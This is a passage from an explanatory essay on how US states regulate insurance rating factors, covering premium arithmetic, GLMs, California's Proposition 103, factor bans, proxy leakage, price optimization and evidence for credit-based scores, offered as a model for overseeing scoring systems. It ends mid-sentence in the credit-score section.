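# Insurance rating-factor regulation as a template for overseeing AI systems that score people

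## How insurance prices people and what regulators are asked to check

Car and home insurers in the United States set premiums using rating factors, which are characteristics of the customer, car or house. Examples include age, annual mileage and, in most states, the customer's credit record. Each state has rules about which factors insurers may use, and state officials have supervised these factors for decades. They read the documents in which insurers set out their prices and evidence, enforce bans on some factors, and in recent years have begun to examine the statistical models that produce the prices.

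Employers, landlords, lenders and benefit agencies also use models to score people. Lawmakers who want to oversee those scores could borrow procedures from insurance regulation, but they would need to determine which ones would work outside insurance. Candidates include banning certain factors, requiring evidence, examining the model, testing its effect on groups, regulating the companies that sell scores, and notifying the person scored.

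### How a premium is built

An insurer starts from a base rate and, as the Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner explains to drivers, adjusts it for rating factors specific to the person and the policy. The adjustment is usually a multiplication. Each factor has a relativity, the number by which it multiplies the price, so that 1.20 means a 20 percent surcharge and 0.95 a 5 percent discount:

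premium = base rate × relativity₁ × relativity₂ × relativity₃ …

Suppose the base rate is 800 dollars a year. The customer is a young driver (1.25), drives few miles (0.90) and has a weak credit-based insurance score (1.40). The premium is then

800 × 1.25 × 0.90 × 1.40 = 1,260 dollars.

Without the credit factor, the same driver would pay 900 dollars, so the weak score costs 360 dollars a year. These numbers are invented, but the structure is typical. Because the factors multiply, the dollar cost of a weak score depends on the customer's other factors. An older driver with the same low mileage and no age surcharge would pay 720 dollars before the credit factor, so the same 1.40 credit factor adds only 288 dollars.

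If the state banned credit scores, this driver would save less than 360 dollars, because the insurer would still have the same claims to pay. A decision about a rating factor mostly changes how much of that total each customer pays. Suppose a second driver differs only in having a strong credit score, with a relativity of 0.80, and so pays 720 dollars. Together the two drivers pay 1,980 dollars. To collect the same amount without the credit factor, the insurer must raise the base rate from 800 to 880 dollars and charge each driver 990 dollars. The first driver then saves 270 dollars, and the second pays 270 dollars more.

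Real rating plans have many more factors. The Maryland Insurance Administration's *Understanding your Auto Insurance Rates* lists age, gender, marital status, annual mileage, driving record, credit history, the vehicle's type and use, and where the owner keeps it. Each insurer weighs these differently, so the regulator warns drivers that quotes from two companies can be far apart.

### The model behind the relativities

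Insurers estimate relativities from their records of past policies and claims, usually with a generalized linear model (GLM), which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others fixed. For example, if young drivers tend to drive older cars, a plain average of their claims would mix the effects of age and car. A GLM separates these effects as far as the data allow.

Goldburd, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Linear Models for Insurance Rating*, a guide for practicing actuaries, set out how it works. The actuary first picks a target to predict, such as the number of claims per insured car or the dollars of loss per insured car. The actuary then picks the predictors, x₁ to xₚ, and relates them to the expected outcome μ for each policy:

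ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₚxₚ

Software finds the values of the coefficients β that best fit the past records. The logarithm on the left is the actuary's choice, and a practical one. Taking exponentials of both sides turns the sum into a product:

μ = e^(β₀) × e^(β₁x₁) × e^(β₂x₂) × … × e^(βₚxₚ)

Exponentiating each coefficient gives a relativity. If x₁ is 1 for a driver with a weak credit-based score and 0 for everyone else, a coefficient of 0.336 gives a relativity of e^0.336, or 1.40. According to Goldburd and colleagues, multiplicative plans are the most common kind in insurance pricing, partly because they are simple to implement.

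The predictors never explain everything. Goldburd and colleagues assign the rest to a random component, which includes both luck and real influences that the model leaves out. If the actuary has no data on driver age, the effect of age becomes part of this component. The relativity for a group is therefore an average over people who differ in ways the insurer has not recorded, so a careful driver in an expensive group pays the group's price.

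GLMs now compete with machine learning, in which software finds complicated patterns that no one specified in advance. In *Insurance Regulatory Issues in the United States*, a study for the Society of Actuaries, Akinyemi, Parker and colleagues (2019) judged GLMs easier to explain to regulators and machine learning likely to be more accurate. A reviewer can go through a GLM's coefficients one at a time and ask the insurer to defend each, but a model made of thousands of small decision trees has no coefficients to review this way.

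### Scores built from conduct

One of the predictors in a rating plan may itself be the output of another model. The best-known example is the credit-based insurance score, which is computed from the same sort of record as a lender's credit score but predicts insurance losses instead of default. GEICO's *Determining Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), a customer guide from a large auto insurer, lists the score alongside age and driving record. *How Are Auto Insurance Premiums Calculated?* (2023), from the consumer group Consumers' Checkbook, found that in most states most companies kept their lowest rates for people with excellent credit, so years of driving without an accident did not guarantee the best price. People have long disagreed about how well the score predicts claims and what that proves.

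In telematics, a phone, a plug-in device or the car itself records driving behavior for use in pricing insurance. The record can include distance, speed, time of day and hard braking, and the insurer or a vendor condenses it into a score. GEICO lists its program, DriveEasy, among the ways customers can reduce their bills. Unlike a credit record, a telematics score comes from the activity that the policy insures, but it requires monitoring the customer's driving.

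Actuaries often fit such scores separately from the main rating plan. *From GLMs to Comprehensive Insurance Pricing* (Chalk, Deacon and colleagues, 2025) includes credit scores and usage-based insurance among its examples of two-stage modeling. This is awkward for a regulator because the rating plan may contain a single line giving a relativity of 1.40 for a certain band of scores, while the choices that put a person in that band are in a different model.

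Both kinds of score are behavioral scores, meaning numbers or categories that a model assigns to people from records of their conduct and that others use to decide how to treat them. A number computed from years of bill payments is a behavioral score, but a surcharge for being 19 is not, because age is not conduct. Outside insurance, an employer may rank job applicants by a score computed from their applications, tests or recorded interviews. A landlord may buy a tenant-screening score based on credit, eviction and criminal records. Lenders use scores to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate, and public benefits agencies use them to flag claims that look fraudulent.

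### Why the states regulate insurance

New Hampshire created the first state insurance commissioner's post in 1850, and by 1871 nearly every state had some law on insurance regulation, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2017). The economic case for regulation is that an insurance policy is a promise to pay later, and a company that charges too little can collect premiums for years before its customers discover that it cannot keep the promise. Most people also cannot decline to buy insurance, because state law makes drivers carry auto insurance and mortgage lenders insist on home insurance.

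The states do this work, rather than the federal government, for reasons of legal history. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), the Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left its regulation to the states. The Court decided the opposite in *United States v. South-Eastern Underwriters Association* (1944). Congress could now regulate insurers, and federal antitrust law applied to an industry whose members pooled their claims data and often set rates together. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, recounts that insurers, state regulators and state legislators all appealed to Congress to settle who had authority over insurance.

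Congress answered with the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, whose text is in the United States Code's *Regulation of Insurance* (2023). Under the act, a federal law overrides a state's insurance law only if the federal law specifically relates to insurance. The act also suspended the main antitrust laws for insurers until June 30, 1948, after which they would apply only "to the extent that such business is not regulated by State Law". Boycotts, coercion and intimidation remained illegal throughout.

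The exemption gave the states a deadline and a strong reason to meet it. Regulators drafted model rating laws through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), where they write shared guidance but which has no regulatory authority of its own. By 1950 every state had a rate law. NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act* (2024) still describes the states' authority as contingent. If a state stopped regulating, insurers there would face federal antitrust enforcement, and the organizations that collect loss data from competing companies could not lawfully operate. Insurers therefore got the antitrust exemption in return for submitting their prices to review. Congress withdrew it from health insurers in January 2021 but kept it for auto and home insurance.

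### What the rate standard requires

The central rule of the model laws was that rates be "not excessive, inadequate, or unfairly discriminatory", and Akinyemi and colleagues found it in the statutes of most states. The wording of the definitions varies. A convenient set appears in the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), a model bill from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), an association of state lawmakers. The bill favors light regulation and has no legal force until a state enacts it.

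A rate is *excessive* if the insurer can expect to earn more from it over the long run than the coverage reasonably warrants. It is *inadequate* if it is unreasonably low and also either endangers the insurer's solvency or threatens to reduce competition substantially or create a monopoly. Both terms concern the total amount an insurer collects. *Unfairly discriminatory* concerns how the insurer divides that total among its customers. This is the part of the standard that applies to rating factors, and a solvent insurer with modest profits can still violate it.

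Insurers routinely charge different prices for different risks, and insurance law chiefly prohibits differences that costs do not justify. "Unfairly discriminatory" therefore means something different here than it would in civil rights law. In Minnesota, for instance, two rates are unfairly discriminatory if the gap between them clearly fails to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses, expenses and risk. On that test, the 1.40 relativity in the example is lawful if drivers with weak scores cost about 40 percent more to insure, other factors being equal, but not if they cost only 5 percent more.

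*Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020) gives the fullest defense of the view that a rating factor need only predict losses, and that insurers need not show that it causes them. Shapo, an insurance lawyer and former regulator, traces the phrase "unfair discrimination" to the Robinson-Patman Act, a federal law that bars sellers from charging different buyers different prices for the same goods when the costs are the same. He bases his view on this history and on later cases. In a 1983 Florida case, the insurance commissioner had tried to ban the use of sex, marital status and school grades because no one had shown a causal link to accidents. The appeals court rejected that argument and treated predictive accuracy as the measure of fairness.

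Shapo accepts that legislatures may forbid a factor that predicts well because they find its use socially unacceptable, as most have done with race. But he denies that a regulator may reject a neutral factor because it falls more heavily on a protected group. He was arguing in 2020 against proposals then before state regulators and legislators, and his account does not describe every state today, because some have added a test of effects on protected groups. Both sides accept pricing by expected cost but disagree about what else a state may require.

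The law can also sharply limit how regulators apply the standard. Under NCOIL's bill, no rate in a competitive market is excessive, and none is unfairly discriminatory unless it classifies people by race, color, creed or national origin. Under those provisions, a commissioner could not strike down the 1.40 relativity in a competitive market even if the insurer had no data to support it. NCOIL counts 17 states whose laws bar regulators from finding a rate excessive in a competitive market, and five more whose laws presume that such a rate is not excessive.

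Illinois is among the 17, but its law is changing. In August 2026, *Pritzker Signs Bills Giving Insurance Department Power to Overturn Rate Changes* (Amacher, 2026) reported that the governor had signed legislation letting the state's insurance department object to home and auto rates on all three grounds. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027, and gives the department 60 days from a filing to notify the insurer of an objection. State Farm had raised rates for Illinois homeowners by 27 percent the year before, citing hail damage. Insurers' trade groups say the new law does nothing about the causes of higher premiums and may leave customers with fewer choices.

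### When the regulator sees the rate

Regulators can apply the standard when they review a rate filing, which contains an insurer's prices, rating factors and supporting evidence. States differ on whether an insurer must file its rates and whether it must then wait before using them. The definitions and examples below come from NAIC's *Rate Filing Methods for Property/Casualty Insurance, Workers' Compensation, Title* (2025), a chart of every state's rules.

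| System | What the insurer must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | File the rate and wait for approval before using it | California, personal auto |
| File and use | File before using the rate; the regulator may disapprove it later | Texas, most lines |
| Use and file | File within a set period after starting to use the rate | Arizona, most lines, 30 days |
| No filing | Keep the supporting records and produce them on request | Wyoming, competitive markets |

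About half the states required prior approval of rates for personal policies when Akinyemi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2019. Many prior-approval states, however, have a "deemer" provision, under which a rate counts as approved if the regulator does not reject it within a certain number of days, so an understaffed department can approve a rate without reviewing it.

Some states combine the systems. Under flex rating, an insurer needs prior approval only for a change larger than a set percentage. Kentucky lets insurers in competitive markets file rates after they start using them, but requires prior approval for rates that would change any single policy's premium by more than 25 percent within twelve months. This limit applies to each customer's premium rather than to the average change. Florida auto insurers may file 60 days before using a rate or within 30 days afterward, but those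 that file afterward must refund any part of the rate the state finds excessive.

### Why insurance is a candidate template

Insurance is a natural place to look for a way to oversee behavioral scores because regulators already examine the factors that insurers use to make predictions about people, often before those factors may be used. The regulators have a legal standard to apply and, in many states, can refuse to allow a factor.

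Regulators have also had to learn to review predictive models. In 2018 the NAIC began building a staff to help states with the models in rate filings. According to a draft manual from the NAIC (2025), a state sends in a model, the staff write a technical report, and regulators in participating states can consult that report through a confidential database. The staff do not recommend that a state accept or reject a model or any variable in it, because that decision belongs to the state. They also do not separately analyze whether a model's results correlate with characteristics that insurers may not lawfully use, or whether the model produces a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group.

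## Deciding which factors and purposes to forbid

A state can forbid insurers to use certain factors, which settles some questions about a rating plan before anyone examines the model. California permits only the factors on an official list and limits how much each one may count. Michigan, Massachusetts and Hawaii forbid particular factors and let insurers choose among the rest. Maryland lets auto insurers use credit history but caps its effect on the price. In much of the country an insurer may use nearly any factor until the regulator objects.

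Regulators have also tried to forbid a purpose. Since about 2015, many have told insurers not to raise a customer's price for being unlikely to shop around, whatever data the insurer used to predict that.

### California's closed list

Proposition 103, which California voters passed in 1988, requires auto insurers to price mainly on a driver's safety record, annual mileage and years of driving experience, in that order of importance. The state's insurance commissioner may also approve optional factors that have "a substantial relationship to the risk of loss", the legal standard quoted in *Court upholds marital status as valid auto rating factor in California* (Rosanes, 2026). Using any other factor is unfair discrimination, even if it predicts claims well, so insurers can't use a newly discovered variable until the commissioner approves it.

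The optional list includes the type of vehicle, its safety equipment, how the owner uses the vehicle, school grades, driver training, marital status, smoking, and how long the customer has stayed with the insurer. It also includes the frequency and average size of claims in the area where the owner keeps the car. California removed gender from the list in 2019. Credit history has never been on the list, which is why California counts as a state that bans credit scoring.

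Approval does not let an insurer use an optional factor at full strength. The regulations also compare the weights of the factors. In outline, a factor's weight is the average amount by which it moves premiums up or down across all the insured cars:

weight = sum over categories of (share of cars × distance of the relativity from 1.00)

Suppose 80 percent of drivers have clean records and a relativity of 0.90, and the other 20 percent have violations and a relativity of 1.40. The weight of driving record is then 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 0.16. The table gives the same calculation for a simplified plan with invented numbers.

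| Factor | Relativities | Share of cars | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving record (mandatory) | 0.90 and 1.40 | 80% and 20% | 0.16 |
| Annual mileage (mandatory) | 0.88 and 1.12 | 50% and 50% | 0.12 |
| Driving experience (mandatory) | 0.95 and 1.45 | 90% and 10% | 0.09 |
| Marital status (optional) | 0.93 and 1.07 | 50% and 50% | 0.07 |
| Local claim frequency (optional) | 0.80 and 1.20 | 50% and 50% | 0.20 |

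The mandatory factors must have descending weights, and each optional factor must weigh less than driving experience. Marital status meets this rule with a weight of 0.07, but local claim frequency, at 0.20, does not. The insurer could shrink the relativities for location to 0.92 and 1.08, which lowers the weight to 0.08. Drivers in the costlier areas would then pay only about 17 percent more than the others, although their expected claims are 50 percent higher. The insurer could instead exaggerate the effects of record, mileage and experience until location no longer outweighs them. Both methods move prices away from the insurer's best estimate of cost. This is deliberate, because the voters wanted driving to matter more than address.

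The details of such a test matter. California's first version compared the mandatory factors with the average weight of the optional ones, so an insurer could offset a heavily weighted optional factor, such as location, with several lightly weighted ones. A 2006 revision applied the test to each optional factor separately.

### Bans on named factors

Most states that restrict rating factors list the ones they forbid. Michigan's 2019 auto insurance reform, which applied to policies from July 2020, prohibits rates based on sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, postal code and credit score. Massachusetts forbids a similar set, including income and credit information. It also forbids the use of age, except for a discount for drivers 65 and over. Hawaii's statute forbids the use of race, creed, ethnic extraction, age, sex, marital status, physical handicap, credit bureau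 rating and length of driving experience, a factor that California requires insurers to use.

A ban on a named factor covers only that factor. Michigan insurers may not use postal codes, but they may still charge different rates in different territories. Michigan's statute also refers to the "credit score", which has left room for insurance scores calculated from the same credit reports, even though most lists of states that prohibit credit scoring include Michigan, such as the one in News-Press NOW (2026). Hawaii's wording is broader, since it forbids an insurer to base a rating plan on the listed traits "directly or indirectly". Read literally, that could also cover a permitted factor that closely tracks a forbidden one, though the statute doesn't specify how closely it must do so.

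With either kind of ban, a reviewer can check a filing for the forbidden factor without judging statistics. If an insurer wants to use a new factor, it must persuade the commissioner to add it to California's list, while in Michigan the legislature would have to notice the factor and forbid it.

### Caps and partial bans

Maryland forbids home insurers from using credit history. Auto insurers may use it to price a new policy, with a discount or surcharge of up to 40 percent, but not to raise the price at renewal.

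A cap of this kind still allows a wide spread. The driver in the earlier example, whose premium is 900 dollars before the credit factor, would pay 1,260 dollars with the largest surcharge and 540 with the largest discount, so one driver could pay 2.3 times as much as another who differs only in credit. Without a cap the spread can be larger. News-Press NOW, citing the insurance comparison site The Zebra, reported average annual premiums of 6,254 dollars for drivers with very poor credit and 1,673 for those with exceptional credit, a ratio of 3.7. A cap limits the extreme cases while leaving the insurer most of the factor's predictive value in ordinary cases.

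A regulator can also forbid a factor for only some types of coverage. Under the Missouri Code of State Regulations, insurers may not use a customer's record of violations or accidents to price fire, theft, uninsured-motorist or comprehensive coverage, which pays for things like hail damage. They may still use the record to price liability coverage, which pays for harm the driver causes. Since a premium is the sum of separate prices for each coverage, a reviewer can enforce the rule by checking which factors are used to set each price.

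### Permission unless the regulator objects

Under the loosest rules, the state forbids a few traits such as race and leaves the rest to the general standard. An insurer can then adopt a new factor on its own, and the regulator needs a reason to stop it. The regulator may also learn of the factor only after it is in use. Under *Rate Regulatory Law Interpretations* in the Missouri Code of State Regulations, insurers submit rates for casualty insurance, which includes auto liability, within ten days after the rates take effect.

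New York's flex-rating system let auto insurers raise rates by up to 5 percent without prior approval. In September 2026, the state's Department of Financial Services proposed requiring its express approval for every increase, to carry out reforms that legislators had passed with the state budget (Insurance Journal, *New York Proposes Rule to Require Prior Approval of Auto Insurance Rate Hikes*, 2026). The department has since finalized the rule, as Simpson (2026) reported on December 3 in *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases*. The rule doesn't forbid any factors. It lets the department question factors before customers pay for them, but only when an insurer asks to raise rates. A change in factors that leaves the overall rate level the same could still raise prices for many customers.

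### California's proposal on marital status

California's list has included marital status since 1996. A court filing on behalf of unmarried drivers put their extra cost at $59 to $100, according to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder, Harvey Rosenfield, wrote Proposition 103.

A group of those drivers sued in 2022. They argued that legislators had overridden the insurance regulation in 2005 by adding marital status to the Unruh Civil Rights Act, California's general law against discrimination by businesses. They did not dispute that marital status has a substantial relationship to losses. On July 16, 2026, in *Ison v. Lara*, a state appeals court rejected their argument two to one.

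Rosanes recounts that all three judges agreed that Proposition 103 requires insurers to comply with later changes to civil rights law. They disagreed about a clause under which the Unruh Act gives no one a right that is "conditioned or limited by law". The majority treated a validly adopted regulation as "law", so the specific rule permitting insurers to use marital status survived the general rule against using it. Presiding Justice Alison Tucher argued in dissent that the statutes authorizing the regulation incorporate the Unruh Act, and so had changed with it in 2005. Under the majority's reading, a legislature that wants to remove an approved factor should name it, because a general antidiscrimination law may not be enough.

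The insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, had defended the regulation in court, and companies in the Farmers group intervened on the same side. On September 16, two months after Lara won, the California Department of Insurance (2026) announced that he was proposing to end the use of marital status. Prices should depend on "how you drive, not whether you're married", Lara said in a statement carried by Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). The proposal must go through public comment before it can take effect, and insurers may keep using the factor in the meantime.

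Lara also said that circumstances such as marriage have nothing to do with how someone drives. That is hard to reconcile with the lawsuit, in which even the drivers challenging the factor accepted its link to losses. Marriage may not make anyone drive better, but married drivers as a group could still cost less to insure. The proposal is easier to defend as a judgment that unmarried people should not pay for that difference.

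### Missouri's proposals

In November 2026, Missouri's insurance department proposed two linked rules on auto rates that would change the state's general standard. *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul* (Romero, 2026) describes them as a ban on raising premiums after accidents that were not the driver's fault and a requirement that insurers justify all rates actuarially by 2028.

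The ban has a precedent in *Rate Increases*, a rule in the Missouri Code of State Regulations that already treats such a surcharge as unfair discrimination. The rule also requires an insurer that raises a premium because of accident claims to tell the customer the reason and the amount. According to the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Summaries of Proposed Rules*, one proposal would limit this rule to policies issued or renewed before January 1, 2028. The other would set standards for auto rates and define when they are unfairly discriminatory.

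The actuarial justification requirement could matter more, since insurers would have to support each price difference with data. Yet the department estimates that the new rule will cost private companies no more than 500 dollars in total. That figure makes sense only if insurers already have the evidence and just need to submit it. Both rules were still proposals in late November, open to written comments and possibly a hearing.

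A Missouri Senate bill would have gone further on one factor by barring insurers from using credit scores to set auto rates. News-Press NOW reported that the bill was before the chamber's insurance committee in January 2026.

### The case for bans and the case against

Supporters of banning a factor often argue that drivers cannot control it. Rosenfield, in remarks on Consumer Watchdog's website, said that voters wanted premiums to depend on "factors within a person's control", such as driving record and mileage. A widow who pays more because she is single cannot remedy that the way a speeding driver can by slowing down.

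Whether people can control a factor does not explain the actual lists very well, though. New drivers cannot choose to have ten years of experience, yet Proposition 103 requires insurers to use experience as a rating factor. People can stop smoking or sometimes move to a cheaper area, but few would want an insurer to pressure them over where they live. Legislators seem to treat control as one consideration among several.

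Another argument comes from civil rights law. Where the law protects marital status, restaurants and landlords may not treat unmarried customers worse, even to save money. Consumer Watchdog argued in *Ison* that voters applied the Unruh Act to insurers for the same reason, and that the commissioner had no authority to make an exception. On this view, a factor's predictive accuracy does not matter. Even Shapo accepts that a legislature may forbid an accurate factor on social grounds.

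Insurers and their allies reply that bans make safe customers pay for risky ones. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, made this argument in *Incoming insurance commissioner endorses premium-raising reforms* (November 2026), opposing a plan by Georgia's incoming insurance commissioner, Keisha Waites, to have legislators ban credit scores and postal codes. R Street argued that some areas have more traffic, accidents and theft, so charging everyone the same price would be unfair to people in safer areas. It also cited a Federal Trade Commission finding that credit-based insurance scores predict claims and may make insurers more willing to accept high-risk customers.

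R Street also claims that bans raise premiums for most people. A ban mostly redistributes the same total, so the average premium need not rise, but most customers could still pay more. Suppose 70 of 100 drivers have strong credit and pay 700 dollars each, while 30 have weak credit and pay 1,300. The insurer collects 88,000 dollars. If it collects the same total without using credit, everyone pays 880 dollars. The average premium is unchanged, but the 70 drivers with strong credit each pay 180 dollars more and the other 30 each pay 420 less.

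R Street also quotes an insurance agency's warning that premiums could rise by as much as 60 percent at some insurers under Washington state's attempted credit ban, which a court later overturned. This is R Street's most alarming number, but it is weaker evidence because it comes from a business that sells insurance and is an upper limit for some companies, not an estimate of the change in the average premium.

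R Street also warns that an insurer which charges too little risks bankruptcy. A company that drops a predictive factor while its competitors keep it faces this danger, because its prices would attract the costlier drivers and competitors would take the cheaper ones. A ban that covers every insurer removes that disadvantage. But if one group costs 600 dollars to insure, another costs 1,000 and the ban makes both pay 800, every insurer has a reason to advertise to the first group and discourage the second. A state that bans a factor from pricing therefore also needs rules on whom insurers may turn away. Proposition 103, for example, requires insurers to sell a policy to anyone who meets its definition of a good driver.

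### How a banned factor leaks back

When a state bans a factor, insurers usually refit their models on the remaining factors, which may partly substitute for the banned one. This is one way proxy discrimination arises, which is the use of a permitted factor that predicts partly because it stands in for a forbidden one.

In a simple hypothetical market, half of drivers cost $600 a year to insure and half cost $1,000. One factor separates the two groups perfectly, so insurers charge them $600 and $1,000. The state then bans that factor. A second factor, which remains legal, matches the first for 80 percent of drivers but does not itself affect costs.

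Among drivers whom the permitted factor marks as low-cost, 80 percent really cost 600 and 20 percent cost 1,000. The insurer's refitted price for them is

0.8 × 600 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 680 dollars.

For drivers marked as high-cost, the calculation gives 0.2 × 600 + 0.8 × 1,000, or 920 dollars.

In the original low-cost group, 80 percent pay $680 and 20 percent pay $920, an average of $728. In the original high-cost group, the proportions are reversed and the average is $872. The ban therefore reduced the gap between the groups from $400 to $144, or by 64 percent.

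The ban also created a new kind of error, because the permitted factor puts one in five low-cost drivers in the wrong category. Those drivers now pay 920 dollars, up from 600 before the ban.

With two groups of equal size, the gap that survives is

remaining gap = original gap × (2a − 1)²

where a is the share of drivers for whom the permitted factor matches the banned one. A match of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss and leaves nothing.

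| Match between the factors | Remaining gap, from 400 dollars |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 16 |
| 70% | 64 |
| 80% | 144 |
| 90% | 256 |
| 100% | 400 |

Because of the square, one weak stand-in does little harm. But insurers have dozens of factors, and a model can combine them. If three permitted factors each match the banned one 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the best price using all three leaves a gap of about 265 dollars, two-thirds of the original difference. Each factor could still look tolerable to a reviewer who checked them one by one. A flexible model with many variables can combine factors this way without anyone intending it.

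Leakage depends on refitting the model without the banned factor. If the actuary instead estimated the model with the banned factor included, and then set prices without it, the permitted factor in this example would get a relativity of 1.00 and both groups would pay 800. But the insurer would then have to collect the trait it may not use, and insurers usually do not have data on race. Real factors are also seldom pure stand-ins for a banned trait. Massachusetts forbids most pricing by age but allows pricing by years of driving experience, which separates most young drivers from most older ones. Some of that factor's effect is probably due to age, and some is due to practice.

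A forbidden factor can also return through a discount, where a reviewer who reads only the list of rating factors would miss it. California's list does not include occupation, but Proposition 103 permits group discounts, and some insurers organized groups around jobs. In a news release that InsuranceNewsNet carried as *California Presents Rules To Prevent Auto Insurance Discrimination* (2021), two consumer groups complained that blue-collar and unemployed drivers paid more as a result, even with perfect records. The state proposed requiring insurers to offer groups equally regardless of occupation, education or income, among other traits, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Department of Insurance Proposes Major Course Correction on Auto Insurance Group Discounts*.

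### Forbidding a purpose

Price optimization means setting a premium partly by how likely the customer is to accept it, rather than by expected cost alone. Airlines do something similar when they charge business travelers more for the same seat, but in insurance it is hard to reconcile with the rule that price differences must follow costs. If two drivers each cost $800 to insure, but one compares quotes every year and the other renews without looking, an insurer that predicts this can charge the first $780 and the second $900 and keep both.

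In *CFA Urges States to Follow Texas's Lead and Ban Price Optimization*, the Consumer Federation of America objects that price optimization raises premiums for loyal customers and for people who lack the time or the choices to shop around, regardless of their risk. Insurers usually defend a rating factor by arguing that it predicts losses, but they can't defend price optimization that way. Their better argument is that all companies use judgment when they turn cost estimates into prices, and that a company that ignores how customers react to a price change will misjudge how many will stay.

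Maryland's regulator issued a bulletin against price optimization in late 2014, and Ohio followed in January 2015. In February, California told more than 750 insurers to stop the practice and gave them six months to file adjusted rates, according to Insurance Journal (2015). Dave Jones, then California's insurance commissioner, said it was illegal to charge people differently based on how sensitive they were to price increases or how likely they were to comparison shop. Florida, Washington, Pennsylvania and other states also issued notices in 2015.

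In November of that year the NAIC published a white paper recommending that customers with the same risk profile not be charged different premiums because of how sensitive they are to price, how likely they are to shop around, or how likely they are to complain. It left room for insurers to consider competition and customer retention more broadly when choosing rates. This distinction is sensible but blurred, because an insurer can divide its customers into groups so small that setting a rate for a group is nearly the same as setting one for an individual.

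A filing by Allstate shows how the practice can work. In 2013 the company asked Maryland to approve a new rating plan. The plan calculated a new price for each customer from expected costs, but many customers were paying much more or much less than that. Allstate proposed to move them toward the new prices gradually, at a pace that depended partly on a model of how likely they were to stay. Maryland's regulators rejected the plan as discriminatory.

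In 2020, journalists at The Markup, working with Consumer Reports, analyzed the filing's records on more than 90,000 Maryland policyholders. They found that the pace of price changes depended heavily on how much a customer already paid. Among customers due for an increase, those with the largest premiums faced rises of up to 20 percent, while for others the limit was about 5 percent. Customers due a substantial reduction would have received almost none of it. Even perfectly accurate cost estimates would have led to the same result, because the transition rule determined how far each customer's price moved toward them.

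Texas has since banned price optimization, and the Consumer Federation of America wants other states to do the same. An explicit ban has an advantage over a bulletin because a bulletin gives the regulator's interpretation of the existing standard, which an insurer can dispute.

### Finding price optimization in a filing

A ban on a purpose is harder to enforce than a ban on a factor because the purpose may not appear in the rating plan. For example, California allows a discount for staying with the same insurer if loyal customers have lower losses, but another insurer could use the same data on customer tenure to find customers who will tolerate a price increase. A reviewer has to find out how the insurer used the data.

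For each category of customer, the most useful comparison is between the indicated relativity, which the loss data support, and the selected relativity, which the insurer proposes to charge. Suppose the data indicate 1.10 for both new customers and ten-year customers, but the insurer selects 1.05 for new customers and 1.15 for ten-year customers. On a base rate of $800, both groups should pay $880, but new customers would pay $840 and ten-year customers $920. If the groups are the same size, the insurer collects the same total as it would without the adjustment, so a check on whether rates are excessive overall would not reveal the adjustment.

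One such departure proves little. Estimates are uncertain, and if the plausible range around 1.10 runs from 1.02 to 1.18, both selections fall inside it. Actuaries also have ordinary reasons for departing from an indication, such as sparse data or a wish to avoid sudden changes. But those reasons should push some prices up and others down, regardless of who is likely to leave. The reviewer can ask for the insurer's retention estimates and compare them with the departures. If the selected relativity is above the indicated one mostly where customers are least likely to switch, the insurer should explain why.

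The retention estimates may come from a model that the insurer did not file, so the reviewer should ask about every model that influenced the selections, including models of demand and customer value. The reviewer can also price pairs of imaginary customers who differ only in something like tenure, previous premium or number of recent quotes. Loss data should support any difference in price.

Transition rules need a separate check, as Allstate's filing showed. A rule that no premium may change by more than 10 percent a year treats customers alike and protects them from sudden large increases. A limit that varies with the customer's current premium, or that restricts reductions more than increases, needs a justification based on cost. The reviewer can detect such limits by comparing the current, cost-based and proposed premiums for each policy, which is roughly the data Maryland had.

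Even a thorough review of one filing can miss price optimization across several. Many insurance groups own more than one company, each with its own approved rates. A group can steer customers who rarely shop around to its more expensive company even when each company's filing complies with the rules.

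## Deciding what evidence a factor must show: the case of credit scores

Where the law does not settle whether insurers may use a factor, regulators have to judge the evidence for it. The credit-based insurance score, which insurers adopted in the 1990s, has been the hardest case. It predicts claims, but no one has established why, and Black and Hispanic customers have lower scores on average than white customers. A regulator could hold it to any of four standards.

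| Standard | What the insurer must show | Do credit scores pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Customers with worse scores have more costly claims | Yes |
| Correlation that survives other factors | The difference remains among customers of similar age, location, driving record and so on | Yes |
| Rational explanation | There is a plausible reason for the connection | Probably |
| Demonstrated causation | Whatever the score measures actually produces claims | No |

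### Correlation with claims

Texas legislators ordered a study of credit scoring amid public anger, with credit-related complaints to the state's insurance department having risen from 40 in 2000 to more than 600 in 2002. The department's *Use of Credit Information by Insurers in Texas* (2004) covered about 2 million auto and home policies, mostly from 2001, from six large insurance groups. Average losses per vehicle fell as scores improved.

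Congress ordered a similar national study from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC's *Credit-Based Insurance Scores* (2007) covered auto policies in force between July 2000 and June 2001 at five companies with 27 percent of the market. The FTC divided customers into tenths by score. For property damage liability, which pays for damage a driver does to other people's property, insurers paid out nearly twice as much on the lowest-scoring tenth as on the highest. Low scorers had more claims, but their claims were about the same size as other people's, except in comprehensive coverage.

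Even so, the score predicts little about any one person. In the FTC's lowest-scoring tenth, there were 12 collision claims a year for every hundred cars, so most customers had none. The Texas department compared this to a coin that lands heads 55 percent of the time. Knowing about the bias hardly helps predict the next flip, but over 1,000 flips you can expect about 50 more heads than a fair coin would give. Insurers sell enough policies to profit from a bias of that size, but a particular customer may pay for years for claims they never make.

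### Correlation that survives other factors

A simple correlation may only reflect who has low scores. Suppose older drivers cost $600 a year to insure and young drivers cost $1,000, whatever their credit. If 60 percent of low scorers are young but only 20 percent of high scorers are, the average costs are
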